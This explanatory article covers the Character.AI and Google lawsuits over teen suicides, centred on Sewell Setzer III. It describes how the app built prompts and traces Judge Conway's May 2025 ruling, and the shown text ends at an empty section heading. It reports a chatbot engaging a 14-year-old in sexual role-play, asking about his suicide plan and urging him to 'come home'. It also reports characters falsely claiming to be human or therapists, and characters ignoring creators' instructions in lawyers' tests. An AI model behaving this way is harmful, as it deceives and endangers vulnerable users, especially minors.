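# The January 2026 settlement of the teen suicide and mental-health lawsuits against Character.AI and Google

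## Character.AI, its users and the legal terms behind the lawsuits

In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle lawsuits in which five families blamed Character.AI's chatbots for their children's suicide or psychological harm. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed the first lawsuit after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability and no details of the terms. Nine months after the settlement agreement, Character.AI entered Chapter 11, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Chapter 11 is a US bankruptcy procedure in which a company keeps operating while it reorganises or sells its assets.

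Character.AI is a website and phone app where people exchange messages with "characters". Users create most of the characters, and the company's language model generates their replies. The service is the best-known companion chatbot, a type of chatbot designed to hold a continuing personal or role-play relationship with its user. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that assesses technology for children, says companion chatbots differ from assistants like ChatGPT because their main purpose is to meet social needs. Companion chatbots talk about feelings and opinions in the first person and maintain the "relationship" across conversations.

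### The company up to mid-2024

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were Google engineers. In 2017, Shazeer co-invented the transformer, a design that lets a model process a huge amount of text at once. It is the "T" in ChatGPT, and the paper that introduced it is by far the most cited in computer science, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025). At Google, the two men worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to Garcia's lawyers, whose account appears in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the pair wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The lawyers say the two men left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies, Inc., the company behind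 Character.AI.

An early version of Character.AI went online in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. In March 2023, when the company was 16 months old and had no revenue, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, TheWrap reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Garcia's complaint put the money raised at $193 million, which probably includes earlier rounds. The mobile app followed in May 2023, along with a contract for computing power from Google Cloud. Both founders returned to Google in August 2024.

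Character.AI's traffic grew from about 300 generated messages per second to more than 30,000 in roughly 18 months, according to ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* (2023), a write-up of a talk by a Character.AI engineer. The engineer believed that only Meta's and OpenAI's AI products had more users.

Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users by October 2024. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) cites an estimate by the web-traffic firm SimilarWeb that over half of them were 24 or younger, and reports that the average user spent more than an hour a day on the platform. SimilarWeb's age group includes both adults and minors, so the estimate cannot show how many users were children.

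### What users did and saw

In 2023 and 2024, Character.AI users chose a character from a list, read its opening message and typed a reply. The characters included fictional people, celebrities, job interviewers and self-described therapists. Chatting was free, and a premium tier at $9.99 a month offered faster responses and some exclusive content.

The chat screen looked like an ordinary messaging app. While the system prepared an answer, an ellipsis appeared beside the character's name, as if someone were typing. Replies could include stutters and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh". Garcia's complaint alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group critical of the company, notes that Character.AI advertised its chatbots as "AI that feels alive".

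Users could also write a persona for themselves, which changed how characters addressed them, and could build new characters to share or keep private. To create a character, a user filled in a name, a short description that worked as a subtitle, and a greeting, which was the character's first message. The user could also add a longer description of up to 500 characters of text and a free-form "definition" of up to 32,000.

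Most creators left those last two fields empty. Lee and Joseph collected about three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025, and found a long description on 33% of them and a definition on only 4%. For most characters, the user had supplied little more than a name and an opening scene, and the company's model supplied the rest. This fits an allegation in Garcia's complaint that custom characters depended mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data. The sample was not random, because the researchers started with creators on the front page and moved on to the accounts those creators followed, but the true share of characters with a definition could be several times higher than 4% and still be a small minority.

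By a conservative count, about one greeting in four in the same study belonged to an identifiable fandom, the following of a particular book, game, show or celebrity. Toxic relationships and arranged marriages were recurring plots. Greetings often cast the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other figures in the scene. Lee and Joseph studied only the greetings, so their findings do not show what teenagers did in the chats that followed.

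The minimum age for an account was 13, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, but the app's store rating was 12 and over until August 2024. A parent whose son downloaded the app in 2023 testified that Apple's store had presented it as fun and safe (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025).

Character.AI had almost no age assurance (methods of checking or estimating a user's age). A guide written after 2024 by Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says that users entered a date of birth and could easily give a false one. (The minimum age in Wales was 16.) Garcia's complaint likewise alleged that the app did nothing to confirm ages. Even teenagers who entered their real date of birth got the same model as adults until the company introduced a separate one for teenagers, which Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second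 lawsuit* (2024) dates to the last weeks of 2024.

### How the system produces a reply

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the passage and repeats. To make the model speak as a character, the company has to give it a passage that would naturally continue with that character's next line. This passage is called the prompt, and the system builds a new one for every message.

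Character.AI published *Prompt Poet*, the tool its engineers used to build prompts, with documentation. One sample prompt in the documentation opens with the company's instructions, which give the model the character's name and state that it is "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans". A fuller sample starts with the date and the character's name, title and description. The character's definition follows, in a narrator's voice, and then the user's persona, any message the user has pinned, and the conversation so far. Both samples end with the character's name and a colon, leaving the model to write the character's next line. The live service also used other information, including current experiments and various attributes of the user, according to James Groeneveld in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, the Chinese translation of a company post on prompt design.

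The last stage is filters, separate programs that check text for forbidden content and can block a reply the model has already written. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* quotes a 2026 version of the company's rules, which describes automated moderation, human review and limits within the models. It is harder to establish how strict the filters were in 2023. Kevin Roose's *Can a Chatbot Named Daenerys Targaryen Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide* (2024) describes most companion apps of the time as more permissive than ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Stronger checks on what users typed came with the teen model at the end of 2024.

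These chatbots stay in character because every prompt restates the role at the top and ends with a cue to speak as that character. In a scene with a medieval queen, the model is unlikely to have her say she is software unless its training or instructions make that likely. Developers also want this behaviour. Lee and Joseph cite research that grades role-play models on how closely they match a character's knowledge and manner of speech.

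A programming error at Character.AI shows how well its model could continue a scene with users' messages missing. Engineers rewrote part of the serving software, and the new version accidentally left those messages out of the stored computation that the model reused from turn to turn. The model was in effect continuing a monologue by the character. Its replies were still coherent enough to pass every automated test, according to ZenML, and the team took three months to find the error.

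The tendency to agree with the user comes partly from role-play, since a partner who keeps rejecting the premise ends the game, and partly from training. ZenML describes a team at Character.AI that adjusted the models using product data on which replies users preferred. Groeneveld likewise wrote that the company kept improving its models to match user preferences. People tend to prefer replies that please them, so a model that learns from their choices learns to go along with them. AI researchers call this sycophancy and have found it in many models. Neither account measures how strong it was in Character.AI's models, so sycophancy in this product remains an inference from the training method.

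Forgetting has a more mechanical cause. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the system sends the chat history again with every new message. When a conversation exceeds the maximum prompt length, the software removes the oldest messages first. It removes more than it needs to because cutting at the same point for many turns in a row lets the company reuse earlier computation. The engineer in ZenML's account thought the company would go bankrupt at once without that saving.

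Developers can give parts of the prompt a priority for removal, and the software always keeps parts without one. In the documentation's example, as the permitted length shrinks, the software deletes the sample dialogue and then the user's message. When only the instructions and the closing cue remain, it stops with an error rather than shortening them. According to ZenML's account, character definitions are also protected. In a chat that lasts for months, a user's early remark about feeling desperate can therefore drop out of the prompt, unless the user has pinned it, while the description of the character as a devoted lover or loyal friend stays in.

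### The legal terms

A lawsuit in the United States begins with a complaint, a document in which the plaintiff (the person suing) alleges what happened and which laws the defendant broke. These allegations are not court findings. In federal court, a complaint needs only a short, plain statement of the claim, with enough facts to make it plausible.

The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early. The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, reads them in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether they would entitle the plaintiff to any legal remedy. The judge need not accept a legal conclusion just because the complaint presents it as a fact. A plaintiff who survives the motion can go on to gather evidence but has not yet proved anything. The story that Google refused to release LaMDA is likewise unproven. It appears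 in a federal judge's order only because the judge had to take Garcia's version as true at that stage.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Duty is the difficult part when someone has died by suicide. Under Florida law, as described by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent another person from harming himself, but a hospital that has taken a patient into its custody does. A more general duty applies to anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who is in a position to control that risk.

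Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The rule developed around physical goods, and the legal treatise that Florida's courts follow gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples without defining "product". Whether an app counts is therefore open to argument.

The chatbot cases involve two kinds of product defect. A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, so every copy has it. The families cited the characters' human mannerisms and the missing age checks as design defects. Failure to warn means the maker did not tell buyers or users about a danger. The plaintiff must show that the missing warning led to the injury, and in Florida the claim fails if the plaintiff already knew of the risk or did not read the warnings the product did carry.

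A wrongful death claim seeks compensation for what the survivors and the estate lost when someone else's wrongful conduct caused a death. It rests on an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective product. Garcia sued in her own name and as the representative of her son's estate. Parents whose child survived cannot bring this claim, so they sue over the child's injuries. The families also accused the companies of deceptive trade practices. Under Florida's consumer law, that claim requires a deceptive or unfair act that caused actual damage.

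A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claims, usually in return for money and sometimes for a change in the defendant's conduct. The court never decides who was right, the parties can keep the terms secret, and the defendant can deny all fault. The settlement announced in the January 2026 filings was a settlement in principle, meaning the two sides had agreed to end the cases but still had to complete the written terms and obtain any court approvals.

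## Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit, 2023 to 2024

Sewell Setzer III, a schoolboy in Orlando, Florida, had just turned 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. Much of what the public knows about those ten months comes from the complaint his mother, Megan Garcia, filed in October 2024, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), which the lawyers Matthew Bergman and Meetali Jain signed. No judge or jury ever decided whether its account is accurate. Garcia makes some of its allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when a client believes something but does not know it first-hand. These include the date Sewell began using the app, 14 April 2023.

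### Ten months on the app

Sewell's parents had made him wait to use the internet and had warned him about bullying and predatory strangers. They had never heard of large language models and thought of AI products as a kind of game. In an interview for CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Garcia described her son as an honour student and an athlete. She had assumed he was using his phone to talk to friends, play games and watch sport.

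Garcia alleged that by May or June 2023, Sewell was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom and his self-esteem had fallen. He quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. She told CBS that he no longer wanted to fish or hike on family holidays. By August he was having trouble at school. The school cited him six times for lateness because he could not wake up, and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he began paying for Character.AI's premium tier with a cash card he normally used for vending-machine snacks.

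His parents sometimes took his phone away, at night or as a punishment, and he would try to sneak it back or find an old device. He once borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to create a new email address so he could open another Character.AI account.

His parents also found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist talked to them about social media addiction and recommended that he spend less time on social media. According to the complaint, neither the therapist nor his parents knew what he was doing on Character.AI.

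Most of Sewell's conversations were with characters named after figures from *Game of Thrones*, a television fantasy series, and he used personas from the same world, including Aegon and Daenero. The character at the centre of the case imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the series, and he called it "Dany". BGR reported that another Character.AI user had created it without a licence from the broadcaster HBO. In his journal, Sewell listed his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. In an undated entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without her and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

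On Friday 23 February 2024, Sewell talked back to a teacher and said he wanted the school to expel him. His parents confiscated his phone until the end of the school year in May. He wrote in his journal that day that he was hurting because he could not stop thinking about Dany. His mother thought he was coping well. She learned only after his death that he had tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. The following Wednesday he found the phone and exchanged a few messages with the Daenerys character. Garcia alleged that he fatally injured himself seconds after the last reply. He died in hospital about an hour later.

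### What the chats show

Garcia's lawyers had access to some of Sewell's conversations. They put screenshots in the complaint and attached the full transcript of one exchange with the Daenerys character. The messages show characters taking part in romantic and sexual role-play with him. Garcia alleged that he had mentioned his age in the chats and identified himself as a minor.

The messages also show that Sewell expressed suicidal thoughts in one conversation with the Daenerys character. The character kept returning to the subject and asked whether he had a plan. When he voiced a doubt, the character replied that this was no reason to hold back. Another exchange, which appears in the amended complaint and which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reproduced in its May 2025 order, is harder to read as encouragement. Sewell wrote that he would keep living so that he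 and Dany could be together again, and asked her not to hurt herself either. The character promised, then asked him to stay faithful to her.

Much of Garcia's case depends on the final exchange. Sewell promised to "come home", and the character asked him to do so as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he could come home right now, and the character urged him to do it. Neither mentioned death in these messages. Garcia believed her son thought he could enter the character's world by ending his life, and she interpreted the messages that way. The software removes the oldest messages from long chats, so the earlier talk of suicide may no longer have been in the model's prompt when it produced the last reply. If so, the reply would seem less like deliberate encouragement, though the product would be no safer.

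It is also unclear how far Sewell believed Dany was real. Garcia alleged that, like many children his age, he lacked the maturity to understand that she was not. A newspaper investigation published the same week as the lawsuit reported that he knew he was talking to a language model. His journal shows a strong attachment, which is compatible with either account.

The records only partly support other allegations. Garcia's lawyers inferred that Sewell used the app's voice feature because the company sent him emails announcing it in January 2024. They knew he had talked to at least two characters that presented themselves as sources of emotional support or therapy. But their screenshots of a "licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy) date from August 2024, six months after his death, and do not show his chats.

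*Garcia v. Character Technologies* links the app to Setzer's death by citing how quickly he declined after April 2023, his last conversation with the chatbot, and his therapist's view that some sort of addiction was causing his condition. The therapist's view is weaker support than it first appears, because it concerned social media and the therapist did not know he used Character.AI.

### The lawsuit in Orlando

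Garcia sued in the federal court in Orlando. The court stamped the complaint 22 October 2024, but the signature page is dated 23 October. Bergman signed for the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm, and Jain for the Tech Justice Law Project, an organisation in Washington. Garcia is also a lawyer, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* calls the case the first wrongful death lawsuit against an AI chatbot company.

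Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The complaint also included up to 50 defendants whose names she did not yet know. She sued Google on the theory that it had helped create the product.

Garcia cancelled any agreement Sewell might have made with the companies so that they could not hold the family to their terms of service. The law often allows this for contracts made by a minor. She asked for compensation and punitive damages. She also wanted the court to order filters for harmful content, a warning that the app was unsuitable for minors, and "algorithmic disgorgement", the deletion of models the company had built with improperly obtained data.

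Garcia's lawyers filed an amended complaint on 9 November 2024, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, and the judge ruled on that version. Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case at a hearing in April 2025. In written testimony to the US Senate that September, Garcia (2025) also cited a second amended complaint. Tech Justice Law's case page lists Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff alongside her. The May 2025 order names only Garcia, so he probably joined later.

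### The claims and the facts behind them

The original complaint had eleven counts. The design defect claim, against Character.AI and Google, concerned the ways the app imitated a person, with characters that used "I", hesitated and claimed to be human. It also concerned the model's training data, which Garcia's lawyers said contained sexual and self-harm material. The lawyers proposed safer designs, including an adults-only service, parental controls, better ways to report harm and characters without human mannerisms. They also suggested charging all users the subscription fee to deter children, though this probably would not have stopped Sewell, who was already paying it.

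To support her failure-to-warn claim, Garcia cited the app-store rating of 12 and over. The chat screen had a line in small type saying that everything characters said was made up, but she argued that it was hard to see and that characters contradicted it. She said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. The defendants answered that she had not alleged that she usually monitored his devices, used parental restrictions or read software warnings.

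The negligence claims, against Character.AI alone, covered the same design and missing warnings, but also alleged that the company should have known of the risks. Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had learned of them while working on LaMDA at Google. The defendants replied that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would give them a duty to protect him.

Another count alleged negligence per se, which treats breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim as careless in itself. Garcia accused the defendants of violating Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act, which, among other things, forbids intentionally simulating sexual activity live online when the person doing so knows, or should know, that a child under 16 is watching. As evidence, she offered Sewell's sexual chats and tests on accounts that gave the user's age as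 13. In one recorded test, the tester typed 80 words and the system produced 4,135, many of them sexual. Filters blocked eight replies during the testing, but the sexual content continued. The defendants said that Garcia had not described any simulated sexual activity. Neither side explained in detail whether written role-play counts as simulated sexual activity under the law.

The deceptive trade practices claim relied on characters that insisted they were human or presented themselves as psychologists and therapists. When a test account with a stated age of 13 asked a character called "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. The defendants argued that Garcia had not shown that any deception harmed Sewell, and the uncertainty about what he believed matters most for this claim.

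Garcia sued for unjust enrichment, which allows a plaintiff to recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. She said the companies had kept Sewell's subscription fees and used his private conversations to train their model. They responded that he had received the premium features in return, and Google added that it had received nothing directly from him.

Garcia also sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. She alleged that the defendants had marketed to children a product they knew was dangerous. The defendants denied that their conduct was outrageous and said that, even if it was, they had not directed it at her. The judge later dismissed only this claim.

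The wrongful death claim was based on the wrongs alleged in the other counts. Two related counts sought compensation for Sewell's own injuries and for the loss of his companionship.

### Why the complaint attacks the design

A lawsuit about the messages alone would have been much harder to win, because US courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited earlier cases that rejected product liability claims over the content of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. A missing age check is easier to compare to a faulty car part. The companies could also argue that the messages were speech protected by the First Amendment, and they later argued that the amendment barred every claim.

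Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide, was another possible obstacle because a user had created the Daenerys character. Garcia's lawyers tried to rule out that defence in advance by arguing that Character.AI itself wrote what its characters said. They pointed out that the site put the creator's name beside a character's greeting, with a note that the system had not generated that text. They reasoned that every later message was therefore the company's own.

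The lawyers also ran tests to show how little control creators had over their characters. A tester created a character called Beth Dutton, after a television role, with an instruction that she would never kiss anyone. She kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another character was instructed never to tell stories but told one as soon as the tester asked. A third, instructed never to swear, supplied a list of swear words. In a new chat it was more reluctant but still gave some. The tests took about two hours in all. They are good evidence that the model can ignore a creator's instructions, but they cannot show how often it does.

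This argument was risky for Garcia because, if the messages belonged to the company, they looked more like the company's own speech, which the First Amendment might protect. Design claims about age checks, parental controls and app-store ratings avoid much of this problem because they do not depend on what any character said. Her objection to human mannerisms is harder to separate from speech, since a rule against "I" or "um" would restrict wording.

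Her lawyers consistently focused on the chatbot's design. In the Tech Justice Law Project press release announcing the lawsuit, Jain said "the deception is by design". In a March 2025 brief quoted by Law360, Garcia argued that the issue was the defendants' decision to design a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, would behave this way.

### The company's first response

Character.AI responded on 23 October 2024 in a post on X, reproduced in TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company said it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" and offered its condolences to the family. The post linked to a list of new safety measures that did not mention Sewell, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2024). The measures included a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line when the system detected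 certain words, and a notice after an hour on the app.

Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that the company already had protections against sexual content and self-harm. He said they applied to all users, although the company had designed them with minors in mind. He confirmed that the app experience was then the same for every age, and said stricter features for minors would follow soon. Laurie Segall, who runs a media company that covers technology, told CBS that as recently as the previous week, her team had tested the app's response to a statement about self-harm and had not seen any crisis resources.

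Ruoti disputed who had written some of the messages. Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and he said the company's investigation had found that Sewell rewrote a number of them to make them explicit. He said the most sexually graphic replies were Sewell's own words. The app marks a changed reply with the word "edited", and Garcia's lawyers had already said that no reply in the complaint's screenshots had been changed unless that word appeared. Where it did appear, they could not tell whether the original was milder or worse, but they said the company should have the evidence.

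Ruoti's explanation could account for the most explicit replies, but it did not establish who wrote the less graphic ones. The statement CBS quoted also did not address the messages about suicide. Google separately told CBS that it had played no part in developing Character.AI and had not yet used the technology it licensed from the company in August 2024.

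## The May 2025 ruling on free speech and product liability

Ruoti's claim that Sewell had rewritten the most explicit messages played no part in the first major ruling, because on a motion to dismiss the judge had to accept Garcia's version of the facts. The defendants therefore argued mainly about the law. Character Technologies filed its motion on 24 January 2025, according to a footnote in Garcia's Senate testimony, and Google and the two founders filed their own. Judge Anne Conway heard the lawyers in Orlando on 28 April. She signed her 49-page decision, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) (2025 WL 1461721), on 20 May, and the court filed it the next day. Conway let Garcia proceed on every claim but one.

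### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment limits the US government's power over speech, including a court's power to award damages over someone's words. Character Technologies argued that Garcia's whole case was an attempt to punish speech. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025), the company said that the Constitution presumptively protects expressive content from such lawsuits unless it falls into an exception like incitement or obscenity. In a later brief, the company called its characters' messages "pure speech", a term lawyers use for words themselves, as opposed to conduct that carries a message, such as burning a flag.

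The company relied on its users' right to receive speech "regardless of its source" (quoted in Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). It cited Supreme Court decisions that protected listeners even when the speaker had no clear First Amendment rights. Calvert considered this argument critical because it let the court avoid deciding whether the speaker was the chatbot or the people who built it. The company added that Garcia wanted a court order that would change how the characters talked to everyone, and that a win for her would discourage the whole generative AI industry.

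The company then turned to precedent. For decades, US courts had dismissed suits that blamed songs, broadcasts and games for violence or suicide. The motion cited cases over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech nonprofit, described others in FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025):

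- In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a plaintiff claimed that a minor had become addicted to television violence and copied it. A federal court in Florida refused to make broadcasters responsible for preventing this and said such a duty would be against public policy.
- In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a California appeals court reasoned that networks facing such a duty would avoid controversial material.
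- In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), which concerned the rapper Tupac Shakur's recordings, a federal court in Texas thought that making companies police their records would leave only the blandest music on sale.

In all of these cases, people had written, filmed or recorded the work before the young person encountered it. Nobody at Character.AI wrote the Daenerys character's replies to Sewell, and the older cases could not resolve whether that difference mattered.

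Garcia's lawyers argued that the company could not assert its users' free-speech rights and that, in any case, a model's output is not speech because no human being intends to express anything by it. They cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1980s case about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners collected money from the public and objected to paying for a business licence. The appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on Blackie's behalf because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. Character Technologies replied that the passage was a three-sentence joke in a footnote and did not address listeners' rights. According to Law360, Garcia also argued that even if the output was speech, the First Amendment did not protect output this harmful.

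### What Conway decided about speech

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. Litigants usually cannot assert other people's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers whose customers would lose access to something. She compared Character Technologies to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher buying age for men than for women. In a footnote, she cited the talking-cat case for the point that a chatbot is not a person, but this did not hurt the company because it was relying on the rights of its human users.

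The company still had to show that what those users received was speech. It compared its characters to people on social media and to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the Supreme Court held to be protected speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway replied that the question was how chatbot output resembled those things, and that the defendants had not developed their comparisons. This part of her reasoning is weak. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world, and a role-play on Character.AI has most of those features.

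The defendants answered Garcia's argument about intent by saying that courts ask about an intended message only when judging conduct, and Conway agreed. But she reasoned that courts use that test to determine whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, so speech itself must be expressive too. She therefore had to decide whether a language model's output is expressive.

For this, she turned to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws on content moderation by social media companies. The majority recognised that a platform's choices about which posts to carry can be a form of expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote a separate opinion, only for herself, about how automation might change the analysis. If a company builds an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, Barrett wrote, the algorithm carries out the company's own expressive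 choice. The answer might be different for an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. Barrett also asked whether any human has chosen to reject a particular view when a company uses a large language model to decide which posts are "hateful" and remove them.

Barrett did not answer that question. Conway wrote that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter at this stage of the litigation". She did not explain the comparison. Her reasoning was presumably that people at the company chose the training data and the general instructions but did not decide what the Daenerys character would tell Sewell on a particular evening, which the model generated from the prompt.

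Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", but she did not rule that it is not speech. The heading of that part of the order includes the words "at this stage", and she cited another Florida decision in which a judge declined to dismiss an early-stage case while the law was unsettled. Courthouse News' headline therefore overstated the ruling, as did Garcia's lawyer Matthew Bergman, who told the outlet that it was the first time a court had ruled "that AI chat is not speech". Associated Press (2025) more accurately reported that Conway had rejected the company's argument "at least for now". The defendants could have raised it again once both sides had gathered evidence.

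### When an app is a product

The defendants also argued that Character.AI is a service and that strict product liability applies only to products. In new kinds of cases, Florida's courts consider the purpose of strict liability and what courts elsewhere have done.

Courts elsewhere had mostly separated a physical object from the ideas it contains. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product for purposes of her claim because the harm came from its expressive ideas. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), an appeals court reached a similar result about games, films and internet material that a killer had allegedly consumed.

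Courts had disagreed about whether social media platforms were products. In 2023, a California state judge found that Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not consider its recommendation algorithm. That same year, a federal judge in California found that some functions of social media platforms were close enough to physical goods to support a product liability claim.

Conway followed two Florida cases about apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), the plaintiff said Lyft's ride-hailing app had distracted the driver who hit them. The state trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas in it. *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024) concerned a dating app that had no age detection and showed users the nearest people first. The opinion recommended treating those features as design choices for which the company could be liable. Neither decision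 bound Conway, and the parties in *Grindr* ended the case before any judge adopted the recommendation.

She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore use product liability law to sue over how the company had built Character.AI, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

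### Sorting the allegations

Three of Garcia's allegations illustrate this distinction. One way to apply it, though Conway did not put it this way, is to ask whether someone could describe the defect and how to fix it without mentioning anything a character said.

The missing age check is clearly a design issue, because the company could add one without changing any conversation. Conway classified it that way, along with the lack of a way to report harmful content.

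The characters' claims to be human are harder to classify as design or expression. Conway did not include them when she listed the characters' human mannerisms as design. Elsewhere in the order, however, she identified the model's "anthropomorphic" (human-like) nature as the alleged defect and cited the part of the complaint that covers those claims, so she seems to have regarded them as design too. Yet "I am a real person" is a statement that does harm only if the user understands and believes it. The classification also depends on the fix. A permanent notice above the chat would not change the character's words, but an instruction never to claim to be human would.

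The Daenerys character's words, such as its reply urging Sewell to come home, count as content, which is how Conway treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. But a lawyer can turn almost any complaint about content into one about design. Instead of objecting to the reply, Garcia could say that the app lacked a system to stop romantic role-play after a user had talked about suicide. That is a claim about design, even though such a system would have to judge what the messages meant. Conway herself treated users' inability to exclude indecent content as a matter of design, although no filter can exclude it without examining the words.

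She tried to connect the two groups by saying that even if the conversations harmed Sewell, they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this would cover nearly everything a character said, since every message depends on how the company built the app. The comparison with Lyft is also imperfect. An alert can distract a driver whatever its content, but Garcia alleged that her son was harmed largely by what the messages meant to him.

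### The claims that survived

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and she did not allow Garcia to rewrite it.

| Claim | Result | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | Survived | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design. |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. She did not have to show that she usually heeded warnings. |
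| Negligence | Survived | By releasing the app, the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control. |
| Negligence per se | Survived | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats simulated sexual activity. |
| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Garcia identified specific deceptions and alleged that Sewell believed the characters were real. |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | It was too early to say whether access to the app was adequate payment for Sewell's data. |
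| Wrongful death and related counts | Survived | Conway did not analyse these separately. |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | Garcia alleged no offensive physical contact, and the conduct was aimed at Sewell when she was not present. |

The negligence ruling was narrower than Garcia wanted. Her lawyers had argued that the company's control over its characters created a special duty to Sewell, but Conway found no legal authority for that. She relied instead on Florida's general rule about foreseeable risks. On the deceptive trade practices claim, she noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held real licences.

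Some claims survived mainly because the arguments on them were thin. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman complained that Conway had passed over obvious problems with the negligence per se claim, including whether the defendants had the state of mind the statute requires. He also objected to the unjust enrichment ruling, writing that courts do not normally examine whether each side of a contract got a fair price, and that almost every business keeps customer data and uses it to improve its products.

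Google remained in the case as both an alleged component supplier and an alleged accomplice. Shazeer and De Freitas had argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that point and allowed the two men to renew their objection after 90 days.

### Section 230

Garcia's lawyers had prepared for a defence under Section 230, but the defendants do not seem to have raised it. All Global News' *Character AI First Amendment Claim* reported that Character Technologies' motion did not address the law. Conway's order discusses the defendants' arguments in detail and does not mention Section 230 either.

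The defendants' reasons for not raising Section 230 do not appear in the order or the reported briefs. One likely reason is that Character Technologies would have had to argue that the user who created the Daenerys character, or perhaps Sewell himself, was responsible for replies that the company's own model had generated. The listeners' rights argument did not require the company to name an author. Nothing in the order prevented the defendants from raising Section 230 later, so the ruling does not show whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies.

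### The dispute over the ruling

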